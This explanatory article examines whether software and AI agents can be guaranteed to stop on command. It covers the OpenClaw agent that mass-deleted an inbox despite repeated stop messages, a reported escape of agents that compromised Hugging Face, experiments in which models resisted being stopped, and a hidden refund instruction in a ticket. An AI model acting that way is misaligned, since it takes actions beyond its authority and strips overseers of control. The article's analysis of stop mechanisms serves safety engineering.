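# Can software be guaranteed to obey a stop command?

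## What it means to guarantee that a program will stop

A stop command is an instruction to a running program, or to the machine it runs on, to stop what it is doing. People give these commands by closing a window, pressing a red button on a factory machine, or typing "stop" to an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send mail and delete files. Often the command is only a message, and the program itself has to carry it out. It may fail to do so if it has frozen, contains a bug or is under an attacker's control. Engineers met this problem in refineries and chemical plants long before AI, and built separate shutdown systems. Lawmakers are now addressing it for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar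 procedure", and a July 2026 bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act.

### A stop message with no effect

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers, in Yue's case a Mac mini, and direct through chat apps. Yue asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told, but it began deleting in bulk. From a phone, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account with a screenshot in which the deletion commands continue despite the messages. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue finally had to terminate the agent on the Mac mini.

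According to Yue, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once, and the condensed version lost the instruction to wait. That accounts for the deletions but not for the failure of the three stop messages. The best evidence on those messages comes from the release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published a day or two later, which add "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to a list of phrases that abort a run. The notes do not mention Yue, but it seems likely that the February software did not recognise these words as a command and passed them to the model as more conversation.

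### The path of a stop command

A stop command can take effect at any of several points between the person who gives it and the world the program acts on, and something different has to act at each point.

| Step | What has to act | How the command can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone who sees the trouble and has a way to give the command | Nobody is watching, or the watcher has no access |
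| Interface | The button, chat app or network link, and the check on who is asking | The link drops the message, or the check rejects the right person |
| Application | The program's own code, or the model inside it | The program is frozen, misreads the message or works against it |
| Operating system | The kernel, the core part that starts and ends programs | Nobody with access gives the order, or the kernel is faulty too |
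| Processor | The chip, which has to cease executing the program's instructions | The kernel keeps giving the program time on the chip |
| Power | Whoever or whatever can cut the supply | A battery or backup supply takes over |
| Outside world | Mail servers, motors and other computers that already hold instructions | They finish the work although the sender is off |

Yue's messages got through the first two steps but failed at the third. Running to the Mac mini let Yue step in further down the path, at the operating system, which can end a program without the program's cooperation.

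The interface must accept valid stop commands and reject everything else. OpenClaw matches a stop phrase only when it is the whole message, so that a passing "stop" in a longer sentence does not abort a run. The interface must also check who sent the command. OSV's *OpenClaw has an unauthorized sender bypass in its stop triggers* (2026) records that, until a fix in version 2026.3.1, people with no authority over an agent could halt its work by sending one of the phrases.

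Within the application, a user can abort a run outright by sending one of the phrases listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model as guidance. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the model receives that message only after the tools already running have finished, before its next decision. The user has to ask the agent to end any background process it has started.

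At the lower levels of a computer system, the person who wants the stop may not be able to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, uses the term "intervention owner" for the party with technical control over the switch at each level. That party need not be the AI's developer or the technology's owner. For example, a data centre operator who can cut power to a chip may not know which program is misbehaving, and the user who does know may have no access to the chip.

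The path also has to carry information back to the person about whether the program stopped. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats systems that contain AI as control structures, with a controller, a controlled process, actuators that carry out commands and sensors that report the result. Yue knew that the stop had failed only because the agent kept printing its commands in the chat. On the phone, a program that kept running without printing anything would have looked the same as one that had obeyed.

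### Cooperative and enforced stops

A cooperative stop takes effect only if the program detects the request and acts on it. An enforced stop comes from outside the program and works whatever the program does. It often comes from the host, meaning the operating system, the hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) and the machine itself.

With an AI agent, one has to define "the program". Perez distinguishes the language model, which only produces text, from the conventional software that acts on that text. If the model requests that a message be deleted, the deletion happens when conventional software, which holds the mailbox password, executes the request. OpenClaw's abort phrases are handled by that conventional software, so they work whether or not the model complies. But they fail if the whole application freezes or an intruder rewrites it. The abort is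 therefore enforced on the model but cooperative with respect to the application. From here on, "the program" means the application logic, which includes both the model and the code that runs it, so the abort phrases count as a cooperative stop.

Every enforced stop depends on some hardware and software working correctly, which together are called the trusted computing base. When Yue ended OpenClaw from the Mac mini, the trusted computing base included the Mac's operating system and processor but not OpenClaw. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard vocabulary for the field, defines trust as "accepted dependence", so calling a component trusted means only that people accept depending on it. A monitor can check the trusted part, and a second monitor can check the first, but the chain has to end in some component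 that people rely on without a further check.

A program also needs to stop in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system, and whatever it controls, without causing harm. For a program sorting an inbox, almost any state is safe. But Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. The EU's AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez complains, does not define the term.

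### Four meanings of "stopped"

People who say that a program has stopped may mean any of these:

- The processor executes no more of its instructions.
- It causes no more effects in the outside world.
- It does not start again until someone with authority starts it.
- No copy of it is running elsewhere.

None of these implies the others. Killing the process on the Mac mini ends its computation there, but the mail server may still carry out deletions it has already accepted. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox stops the deletions, but the agent keeps computing. Avižienis and colleagues define a shutdown as an intentional halt of service by an authorised entity, where "service" means behaviour as users perceive it. A program that kept computing without users perceiving it would satisfy that definition.

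Restarting OpenClaw may not stop a job, even though restarting is most people's first idea when a computer misbehaves. In OpenClaw's current design, a session that was running when the software shut down in an orderly way is instructed to resume when the software starts again. Only an explicit stop or interrupt ends the session for good.

As for copies, Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. This protected its own machines, but it had no switch for agents running on someone else's. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several kill switches at once, with different owners who have to coordinate.

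### How programs go wrong

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria and identify 31 likely combinations. A coarser division is enough for a stop command. Aberrant behaviour, meaning any departure from what people intended a program to do, can be divided into four kinds according to what happens to the request to stop.

The program may hang or crash and never read the stop request. Faulty logic may cause it to mishandle the request. If an outsider has compromised the program, the intruder's code controls how it responds. Or the program may pursue a goal that stopping would defeat, so it processes the request correctly but acts to prevent the stop, as AI models have done in experiments. Perez contrasts this with older machines such as trains, which resist their brakes only through momentum, whereas a capable agent can work out how the brakes operate.

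Yue's case looks like the second kind. Nothing crashed, and the account contains no sign of an intruder or of a program with a goal of staying on. It may not have involved a bug in the narrow sense. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the intended function. If a list of stop phrases leaves out what a frightened person types, the program can work exactly as specified and still not stop when that person asks it to.

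The four kinds are harder to tell apart in an emergency than in theory. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a paper on groups of robots, gives the example of a robot that sends no observations because its wheels are broken, which the other robots cannot distinguish from one that has stopped on purpose. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) similarly assumes that language models working in a team cannot tell a member's honest mistakes from deliberate manipulation. A stop procedure that first requires a correct diagnosis is therefore a poor one.

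### Silent faults and arbitrary faults

Engineers who build reliable systems from unreliable parts care less about why a component fails than about what it may do afterwards. In the mildest case, a failed component gives either the right output or none. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), defined a stricter version, the fail-stop processor. It halts instead of making an error that other processors might see, and the others can detect that it has halted and read the part of its storage that survives. The most severe failures are Byzantine faults, named after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals, some of whom may be traitors. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different false messages to different recipients and coordinating with other faulty components.

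Tolerating Byzantine failures takes more machines than tolerating fail-stop failures. Suppose a service runs as identical copies on separate machines, and up to *t* of them may fail. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) shows that *t* + 1 copies are enough if failures are fail-stop, because any copy that still answers is right. If failures are Byzantine, the service needs 2*t* + 1 copies so that the correct ones outvote the faulty ones. It needs 3*t* + 1 if the copies must also agree on their inputs by exchanging messages that a faulty copy can falsify. Surviving one failure therefore takes two, three or four machines, depending on the case. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the 3*t* + 1 requirement to AI, treating a misbehaving or malicious AI component as a Byzantine one.

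A component that reliably goes silent when it fails hardly needs a stop command, because the fault stops it. Crashes come close to this, but a program may keep acting if its logic is wrong, it has been compromised, it has contrary goals, or it hangs in a loop that repeats its last action. For these faults the cautious assumption is the Byzantine one, that the component may do anything, though this may be overcautious for most machines most of the time. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) objects to the two-way split between crash and Byzantine faults because most computers fail by crashing and only occasionally behave maliciously, and it argues that designers should reason with probabilities. Schneider advised assuming fail-stop behaviour for most applications and tolerating Byzantine faults where lives depend on the system.

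*GeoShield* (2025), a design for control systems spread over several regions, sets aside one kind of Byzantine fault, in which a compromised machine behaves exactly like a healthy one. Other machines cannot detect the fault without a trusted way to look inside, and it causes no harm while the machine behaves this way. Setting it aside is reasonable when others can check the machine's work as it goes along. It is less reassuring for a stop command, which a program may receive once a year or never. A fault in how the program handles that command can stay hidden while the program behaves well and appear only when someone needs it to stop.

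### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee that a program will stop has this form: for every behaviour of the program within a stated range, if assumptions *A* hold and someone gives the command at time *t*, then property *S* holds from time *t* + *d* onwards.

*S* is one or more of the four meanings of "stopped", plus a safe state if the program controls something dangerous. Leaving *S* vague makes the guarantee easier to give but much less useful.

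The delay *d* matters as much. Without it, the guarantee is only that the program will stop eventually, which no observation can refute because the program might always be about to stop. With a deadline, a late stop is a fault that others can detect. *GeoShield* uses deadlines this way and counts a late message as a failure even if its content is correct. By this measure, an ordinary message to OpenClaw carries a weak guarantee, because it waits until the slowest running tool finishes.

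A guarantee also depends on *A*, its assumptions about faults and the environment. Avižienis and colleagues require a specification of dependability to name the classes of fault it covers and the environment in which it applies. Schneider preferred to state how many components may fail, because that makes the assumptions explicit and an average time between failures does not. If more components fail, the system may keep working, but nobody can guarantee it. He also warned that a design that relies on faulty parts behaving in a particular way may fail when they behave differently. "The program will stop when told, provided that it is working properly" is a fragile guarantee of this sort. It may be true, but its assumption fails in the same situations that lead someone to press the stop button.

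### The argument for a stop from outside

That observation leads to an argument which people make about ordinary software, industrial machines and AI agents alike:

1. A guarantee of stopping has to cover aberrant behaviour, because that is when people most need the stop.
2. A cooperative stop works only if the program reads the request, recognises it and carries it out.
3. Every kind of aberrant behaviour can defeat at least one of those steps.
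4. The same is true of any other stop mechanism that the program is able to alter, disable or get around.

A guaranteed stop must not depend on the thing being stopped. Perez reaches this conclusion for AI agents and holds that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot change or evade.

A stronger version of the argument adds a fifth premise, that operating systems and hypervisors are also software with their own bugs, and that an intruder or a capable agent may take them over. In this version, only a control enforced by hardware can guarantee that a program will stop.

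## How ordinary software fails to carry out a stop command

Most programs stop cooperatively. A stop command sets a flag, a true-or-false value in memory. The program checks the flag from time to time and shuts itself down if it is set. The cancellation features built into Java, C# and Go, three widely used programming languages, work this way. These features can fail even when there is no intruder and the program has no goal that stopping would defeat. *Cancellation in Systems* (Sethi, Pan and colleagues, 2022) collected 156 task-cancellation bugs from 13 popular open-source systems, most of them databases and data-processing engines.

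### A loop that checks a stop flag

```
stop_requested = false

when the stop command arrives:
    stop_requested = true

while stop_requested is false:
    task = queue.take()        # wait for the next task
    process(task)
clean_up()
```

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others. Here, one thread receives the stop command and another runs the loop, which checks the flag only at the start of each round.

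Suppose each task takes 40 seconds. A command that arrives 5 seconds into a task waits 35 seconds, because the loop does not check the flag until the task ends. The average wait is 20 seconds and the longest is 40, plus the time the clean-up takes.

Tasks of uneven length make this worse. If nine tasks in ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes 310, the average task still takes 40 seconds. But the long tasks fill 310 of every 400 seconds, so most commands arrive during one of them, and the average wait rises to about two minutes. A guarantee needs a deadline that covers the worst case, here 310 seconds plus the clean-up. A programmer who does not know how long the longest task can run cannot set that deadline. Checking the flag inside `process` as well, say every half second, would cut the worst case to half a second plus the clean-up.

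### Six ways to break the loop

If the queue is empty, the call `queue.take()` puts the thread to sleep until a task appears, and setting the stop flag does not wake it. Spark, an engine for processing large data sets, had this bug, and its worker threads could keep waiting indefinitely after a user cancelled the job. The usual fix is to use the language's own interrupt signal, which makes many waiting calls return early.

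An infinite loop has the same result, but keeps the processor busy instead of idle. If `process(task)` contains a loop whose exit condition never becomes true, the thread never returns to the line that checks the flag. In Hive, a data-warehouse system, such a loop blocked part of the system's input and output and could have made a whole cluster of machines unavailable. The loop occurred because the program had dropped an earlier stop signal.

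A lock lets only one thread at a time use some piece of data. In a deadlock, two threads each hold a lock that the other needs, so both wait forever. A deadlocked worker never checks the stop flag, and if the code that receives the stop command needs one of the same locks, it gets stuck too and never sets the flag. A thread can also wait forever for an event that can no longer happen. In Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, one task waited for a completion notice from another task that had already failed and would never send it.

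Some programs have no flag and put the stop command in the same queue as the work:

```
while true:
    message = queue.take()
    if message is "stop": break
    process(message)
```

If a stop command is queued behind 30 tasks of 40 seconds each, it waits 20 minutes, even though every part of the program is working as intended. The remedy is a separate kind of stop request that goes ahead of the queue. Joshi (2026) describes it in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that turn a model's replies into actions.

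The program can also receive the stop signal and throw it away:

```
process(task):
    try:
        sleep(10 seconds)
    catch Interrupted:
        do nothing             # the stop signal ends here
```

An exception is an error signal that travels up through a program until some code catches it. In Java, interrupting a sleeping thread raises an exception and clears the thread's flag, so the exception is the only remaining record of the stop command. The code above catches it and does nothing, so the loop continues. In Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, the main function had a correct stop routine, but a function it called discarded the exception before it could reach that routine. About 15% of the Java bugs that Sethi and colleagues studied were of this kind.

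`process` often hands part of the task to a worker, which may be a second thread or another machine. Stopping the loop does not stop the worker unless someone has written code that passes the command on. Spark used to keep running computationally heavy jobs after the user had closed the session that started them, because no code cancelled a session's jobs when it ended.

Code with none of these faults can still fail to stop a task because of timing. In several of the systems, including Cassandra, HBase and etcd, a stop request could be lost if it arrived just after the task did, or at the same time as another stop request for the same task.

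All but nine of the 156 bugs, which were miscellaneous, are spread fairly evenly across three stages of a stop command. In 49 the program went wrong in deciding when or what to cancel, in 46 it failed to deliver the request properly, and in 52 the task received the request but did not carry it out properly. These counts cannot give a failure rate, since nobody counted the cancellations that worked. The true number of bugs is probably higher, because programmers rarely test this code. Sethi and colleagues also searched the then-latest versions of the same systems automatically for five typical mistakes and found around 200 more instances, though not all of these would cause serious trouble.

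Some of the bugs also broke the return path, which tells a person whether the program stopped. Hive, Spark and the database InfluxDB each had a bug that made them report a job as cancelled while it was still running. Joshi found the same fault in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop agent program. In all three trials, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command made Crewroom immediately record the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and did its work. Crewroom then exited with the code that means success. It had passed a test that no new tool starts after a stop, but that test did not cover tools already running.

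### Why programmers still choose cooperative stops

The alternative is to kill the task from outside, whatever step it has reached. Suppose a program moves money by subtracting 100 from one account and then adding 100 to another. If the kill comes between the two steps, the 100 leaves the first account and never reaches the second. Threads of one program also share memory, so killing one thread can leave the others working with half-changed data, or waiting for a lock that the dead thread never released. Java once gave programmers a way to kill a thread outright, but its developers now advise against using it.

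Designers of agent software also avoid forced termination. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a version of OpenClaw hardened for regulated industries, in which an operator can pause or stop each agent. The stop takes effect when the agent's code next calls `checkpoint()`, between actions. Metere rejected forced termination because it can leave shared data "in an inconsistent half-mutated form".

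Giving a program the chance to clean up is a good reason to use a cooperative stop, but it doesn't ensure that the program cleans up correctly. In 34 of the 156 bugs, the program stopped but cleaned up incorrectly. Solr, a search engine, marked an unfinished log as active after a cancelled recovery, which risked losing data. In HBase, a database, a cancelled task left behind modified data that later tasks could use as if it were valid.

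Many databases avoid the problem with transactions. They keep a group of changes provisional and apply all of them or none, so an interruption at any moment leaves the old data intact. A program built entirely this way would lose little if the operating system forcibly killed it. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest for programs not designed to survive interruption, and for actions such as sending an email, which no transaction can undo.

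### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build AI agents on a framework, a software library that calls the model, runs the tools it selects and supplies the stop controls. The documentation for these controls often guarantees little. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, compares several such controls. In A2A, a protocol through which agents exchange tasks, the software attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". In the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent runtime that passes a cancellation on to the tools that support it.

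Frameworks also offer approval gates, which pause a run so that a person can approve or reject an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a study from July of that year, tested whether these gates, along with cancellation and timeouts, do what their names suggest. Khan wrote down what an operator would expect as a "barrier contract" with four clauses:

- B1, approval: between the pause and the person's decision, none of the run's gated actions takes place.
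- B2, rejection: an action that the person rejects never takes place.
- B3, resumption: when the run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: once the caller has seen that the run has stopped, no further action of that run takes effect.

An action takes place at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo it by itself. For an email, this is when the tool hands it over for delivery. Computation before that point does not count as an action. The contract therefore concerns effects on the outside world, so a run can satisfy it while its code is still executing.

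No framework formally promises these clauses. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes a feature that can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A reader would take that to mean that the whole graph of steps pauses. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves each framework's maintainers to decide whether a given behaviour is a bug.

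### The probes and their results

Khan tested the frameworks with probes, very small programs that contain no language model and no randomness. Each tool in a probe writes one line to a log at its commit point, so the log shows when an action took place and how many times. Before running a probe, Khan fixed what would count as a violation:

- An action that runs alongside an approval gate takes place during the pause.
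- The person then rejects, but the action has already happened.
- A step performs an action and then asks for approval, and the action happens again when the run resumes.
- A caller cancels a run while a tool is working, sees the cancellation confirmed, and the tool's action happens afterwards.
- A deadline passes, the caller receives a timeout, and the action happens afterwards.

None of the six frameworks kept the whole contract.

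| Framework | Action happens during the approval pause, so rejection comes too late | Action repeats on resumption | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
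| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No; it refuses to set a timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before an action; people review afterwards | Not tested | Yes | The action happens, and only then does the caller receive the timeout |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout of their own for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from the surrounding program.

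A worker thread can keep running after its parent is cancelled. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool, which regularly hands control back to a scheduler, and LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK all cancelled such tools cleanly. When Khan ran the same tool on a worker thread, it still acted after the cancellation. An operator who presses "cancel" cannot see which kind of tool is running. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version carried on, because the language cannot interrupt that kind of operation once it has begun.

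Some of these faults are avoidable. The two versions of LangGraph repeat actions because they restart an interrupted step from its beginning, while three other frameworks save finished work so that they do not redo it. The OpenAI SDK refuses to set a timeout that it cannot enforce, so the operator is not misled into relying on one.

### How an action completes while a run is paused

The most serious failure is the one at the approval gate, since people put gates in front of actions that they cannot undo. It happens as follows:

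1. The agent's plan contains two branches that do not depend on each other. One asks a person for approval, and the other sends an email.
2. The framework puts both branches into the same step and starts them together, to save time.
3. The first branch reaches the gate. The gate suspends that branch only.
4. The second branch has no gate in its path, so it sends the email.
5. The step ends. Only now does the framework return control to the program that called it and report that the run has paused.
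6. The person reads the request and rejects it, but the email has already gone.

Answering faster would not help, because the email is sent at stage 4 and nobody can answer before stage 5. Khan tested this with pauses from zero to two seconds, and the action took place during the pause in all 20 trials at each setting. In another demonstration, the second branch sent a real web request to a local server, which received it about half a second before the rejection.

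To test whether the layout of the probes was responsible, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with three to eight steps and one approval gate. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, because the pause stops the framework from starting new steps. Nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. An approval gate in LangGraph therefore reliably blocks the actions that depend on it, but parallel actions in the same step still run, so it is dangerous for a developer to rely on the gate to pause the whole workflow.

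### How often the fault does harm

The probes show that the frameworks allow the fault, but an agent triggers it only if its model requests a consequential action in the same reply as something else. Khan gave several models ten tasks written to make such replies possible. GPT-4o produced them in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash in none.

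Khan then took the three tasks that provoked the fault most and ran them in LangGraph with four live models, with 300 runs per model. An action took place during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model produced the risky kind of reply, the action went through. The experiment's design made this almost certain, because it put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 runs therefore show how often these models gave such replies on tasks chosen to elicit them, and can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents fail.

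The figure was much lower on more natural tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a third-party benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns in which they called tools. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. Only GPT-4o put two or more changes into one reply, which it did in 9 of its 52 replies that contained a consequential action.

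Khan calls the everyday fault latent because it is present in the framework but the models' habits seldom trigger it. Those habits are a weak safeguard because they vary with the task and the model. On five jobs that naturally involve two consequential steps, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. Hostile text can also trigger the fault. When Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and the refund went through during the pause each time. Stronger models are now available, so these rates may have changed, but the probe results do not depend on any model.

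There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly describe failures of these controls, including repeated actions and cancelled runs that carried on. Five concern parallel approval requests, but none describes an action that took place while the user was still deciding. Users may not have noticed, or it may rarely happen.

### Rebuilding on a more reliable engine

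Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a durable-execution engine that records every completed step of a job so that the job can continue after a crash. Temporal did not repeat an action when a run resumed, because it reused the recorded result. The other failures remained. An action on a parallel branch took place while the run was waiting for approval, and an activity that had passed its deadline still completed.

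Temporal's documentation explains that cancellation is cooperative. A running activity receives a cancellation only if it sends regular progress signals, called heartbeats. An activity that sent heartbeats stopped without acting. The same activity without heartbeats finished its work after the cancellation had reached the caller. Khan does not count this behaviour as a mismatch, because Temporal does not suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others. But a developer who moved an agent to Temporal for a dependable approval gate would still have to build one.

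Khan argues that the gate needs a separate mechanism. Suppose a framework runs branches in parallel and its gate suspends only its own branch. When a gated branch and an acting branch share a step, the framework has three options. It can make the acting branch wait, which gives up the parallelism. It can let the branch act during the pause. Or it can allow each action only if a component that tracks whether the run is paused approves it at the moment of acting. The argument would allow framework maintainers to build that component in, but Khan put it outside so that one gate would work with many frameworks and keep working after they were updated.

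### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a small separate program. Before a tool acts, it submits the action to SoundGate with an identifier for the run, a key that identifies the action, and a mark for whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action once, refuse it as a duplicate.
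3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise release it.

SoundGate intervenes only when an action is about to be released. A worker thread that outlives its cancelled run can keep computing, but SoundGate refuses its action when the thread submits it. Of the four meanings of "stopped", SoundGate provides only the one about effects in the outside world. It cannot recall an action it has already released. A hold applies to a single action, so other branches can keep reading data in the meantime.

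With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause, and the gate blocked every violation that the probes had found in the six frameworks. Khan also tested whether it interfered with legitimate work by running 20 τ-bench shop conversations in which every change was approved immediately. All 20 changes that the agent submitted went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change and a maximum of 3.3, in conversations that lasted over half a minute. A version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash cannot erase it, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. If SoundGate is down, tools have to treat no response as a refusal, so an outage halts every gated action.

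Khan also checked the rules mathematically. Computer-checked proofs show that a model of the gate's decision logic keeps its safety properties for any number of runs and actions, and an exhaustive search of about 75 million states of that model found no violation. Another tool ran the real code through the possible orderings of two competing threads. The evidence that the code matches the model comes from testing, in which the two agreed on all of 12 million random operations. The checking exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The gate's safety still depends on the compiler, the standard library, the operating system and the network working correctly.

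### Complete mediation

All of these results hold only under complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the control meant to check it. Even a control with perfect rules cannot stop an action that bypasses it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed complete mediation among their principles of secure design in 1975.

The checkpoints in enclawed are a poor example of this principle, although Metere cites it in their favour. The agent's code has to call them, and an action that happens between two checkpoints isn't stopped. The network guard in the same software follows the principle more closely. It replaces the functions that JavaScript code uses to open connections, so most code has to go through it even if the programmer forgot to add a check. Metere acknowledges that an agent can still get round the guard by starting a separate program, such as `curl`, that opens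 its own connections.

The simplest form of SoundGate has the same weakness. A developer adds a wrapper of about 20 lines and must route every tool that acts on the world through it. Khan considers finding all those tools in a large codebase to be the real work of using the system. If the developer misses one, that tool acts unchecked and without warning. Some gaps are easy to overlook. For example, in 117 of 1,000 runs, Llama called tools that did not exist. A framework that passes unknown tool names to a general-purpose handler would let each of those calls bypass the gate.

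Khan's stronger versions use the operating system to close the gaps. One places the tools in an isolated network from which they can reach only SoundGate, and another makes the kernel refuse connections to any other address. A forgotten tool fails with a network error the first time it tries to act, which alerts the developer. Network rules do not cover files or memory shared with other programs, so Khan tested separate restrictions on those. The restrictions blocked all three channels tested, each of which had let an unrestricted tool through. A real deployment would also need something on the other side of the gate to send the approved email, since the confined tool cannot reach a mail server.

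With the wrapper alone, the stop is still cooperative in the sense used here, because code inside the application has to submit each action. The operating system's restrictions add an enforced part that doesn't depend on every tool submitting its actions. Even with these restrictions, the program that submits an action also marks whether it needs approval, so an intruder who controlled that program could submit a payment marked as needing none. Khan excludes such programs from the guarantee. To cover them, the gate would have to determine from the action itself whether a person needs to approve it.

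## Whether obedience can be proved or tested in advance

Khan's gate checks each action as the program takes it, but most operators would rather know beforehand that a program will stop when told. They can examine the code and try to prove that it will, or they can send the program many stop commands and count the failures. Each method works for some programs but not all.

### A program that no checker can judge

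Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It reads the code of any program and always gives the right answer, yes or no, to the question "Will this program exit if someone sends it a stop command?" Now take any program P and any input x, and wrap them like this:

```
wait until someone sends "stop"
run P on input x
exit
```

The wrapper runs P on x as its clean-up routine, so it reaches its last line only if P finishes. It therefore obeys the stop command if and only if P halts on x. Someone could find out whether P halts on x by giving the wrapper's code to the checker, without running either program.

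A perfect checker of obedience would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's code and input whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. In its modern form, the proof supposes that a function `halts(p, y)` always gives the right answer, and uses it to write another program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
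    else: exit
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `halts` returns yes and exits if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so no perfect `halts` can exist, and neither can a perfect checker of obedience.

A checker can still be right about millions of programs, but it will give a wrong answer or no answer for some others. These hard cases can be short and look ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A clean-up routine that searches for an exception, and finishes when it finds one, halts only if the conjecture is false. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same search to build a short, readable program that nobody can certify as safe without proving the conjecture.

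### Rice's theorem and superintelligent AI

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that the problem extends far beyond halting. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a checker can easily tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

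*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which uses the wrapper again. Suppose that a program that never produces a result lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. A new program first runs P on x and then behaves like q. This new program has the property exactly when P halts on x, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that never produces a result has the property, the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

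In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They describe a program, `HaltHarm`, that runs an arbitrary program and then a routine that harms people. The harm occurs only if the arbitrary program halts, and no procedure can decide whether every program halts, so none can decide whether every program will harm anyone. They extend this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to simulate any other program. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it in all cases, although approximate methods might bring the error rate close to zero.

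The theorem uses a demanding definition of containment, under which a control strategy must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. It rules out a program that always correctly determines when to stop the machine. It does not rule out a switch that halts the machine whenever an operator presses it, because such a switch does not have to predict anything.

### Programs written to be checkable

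*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published within weeks by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, an engineer who wants a provable stop would write a clean-up routine that, say, closes at most ten files and gives up on each after a second, rather than put an arbitrary P in the routine.

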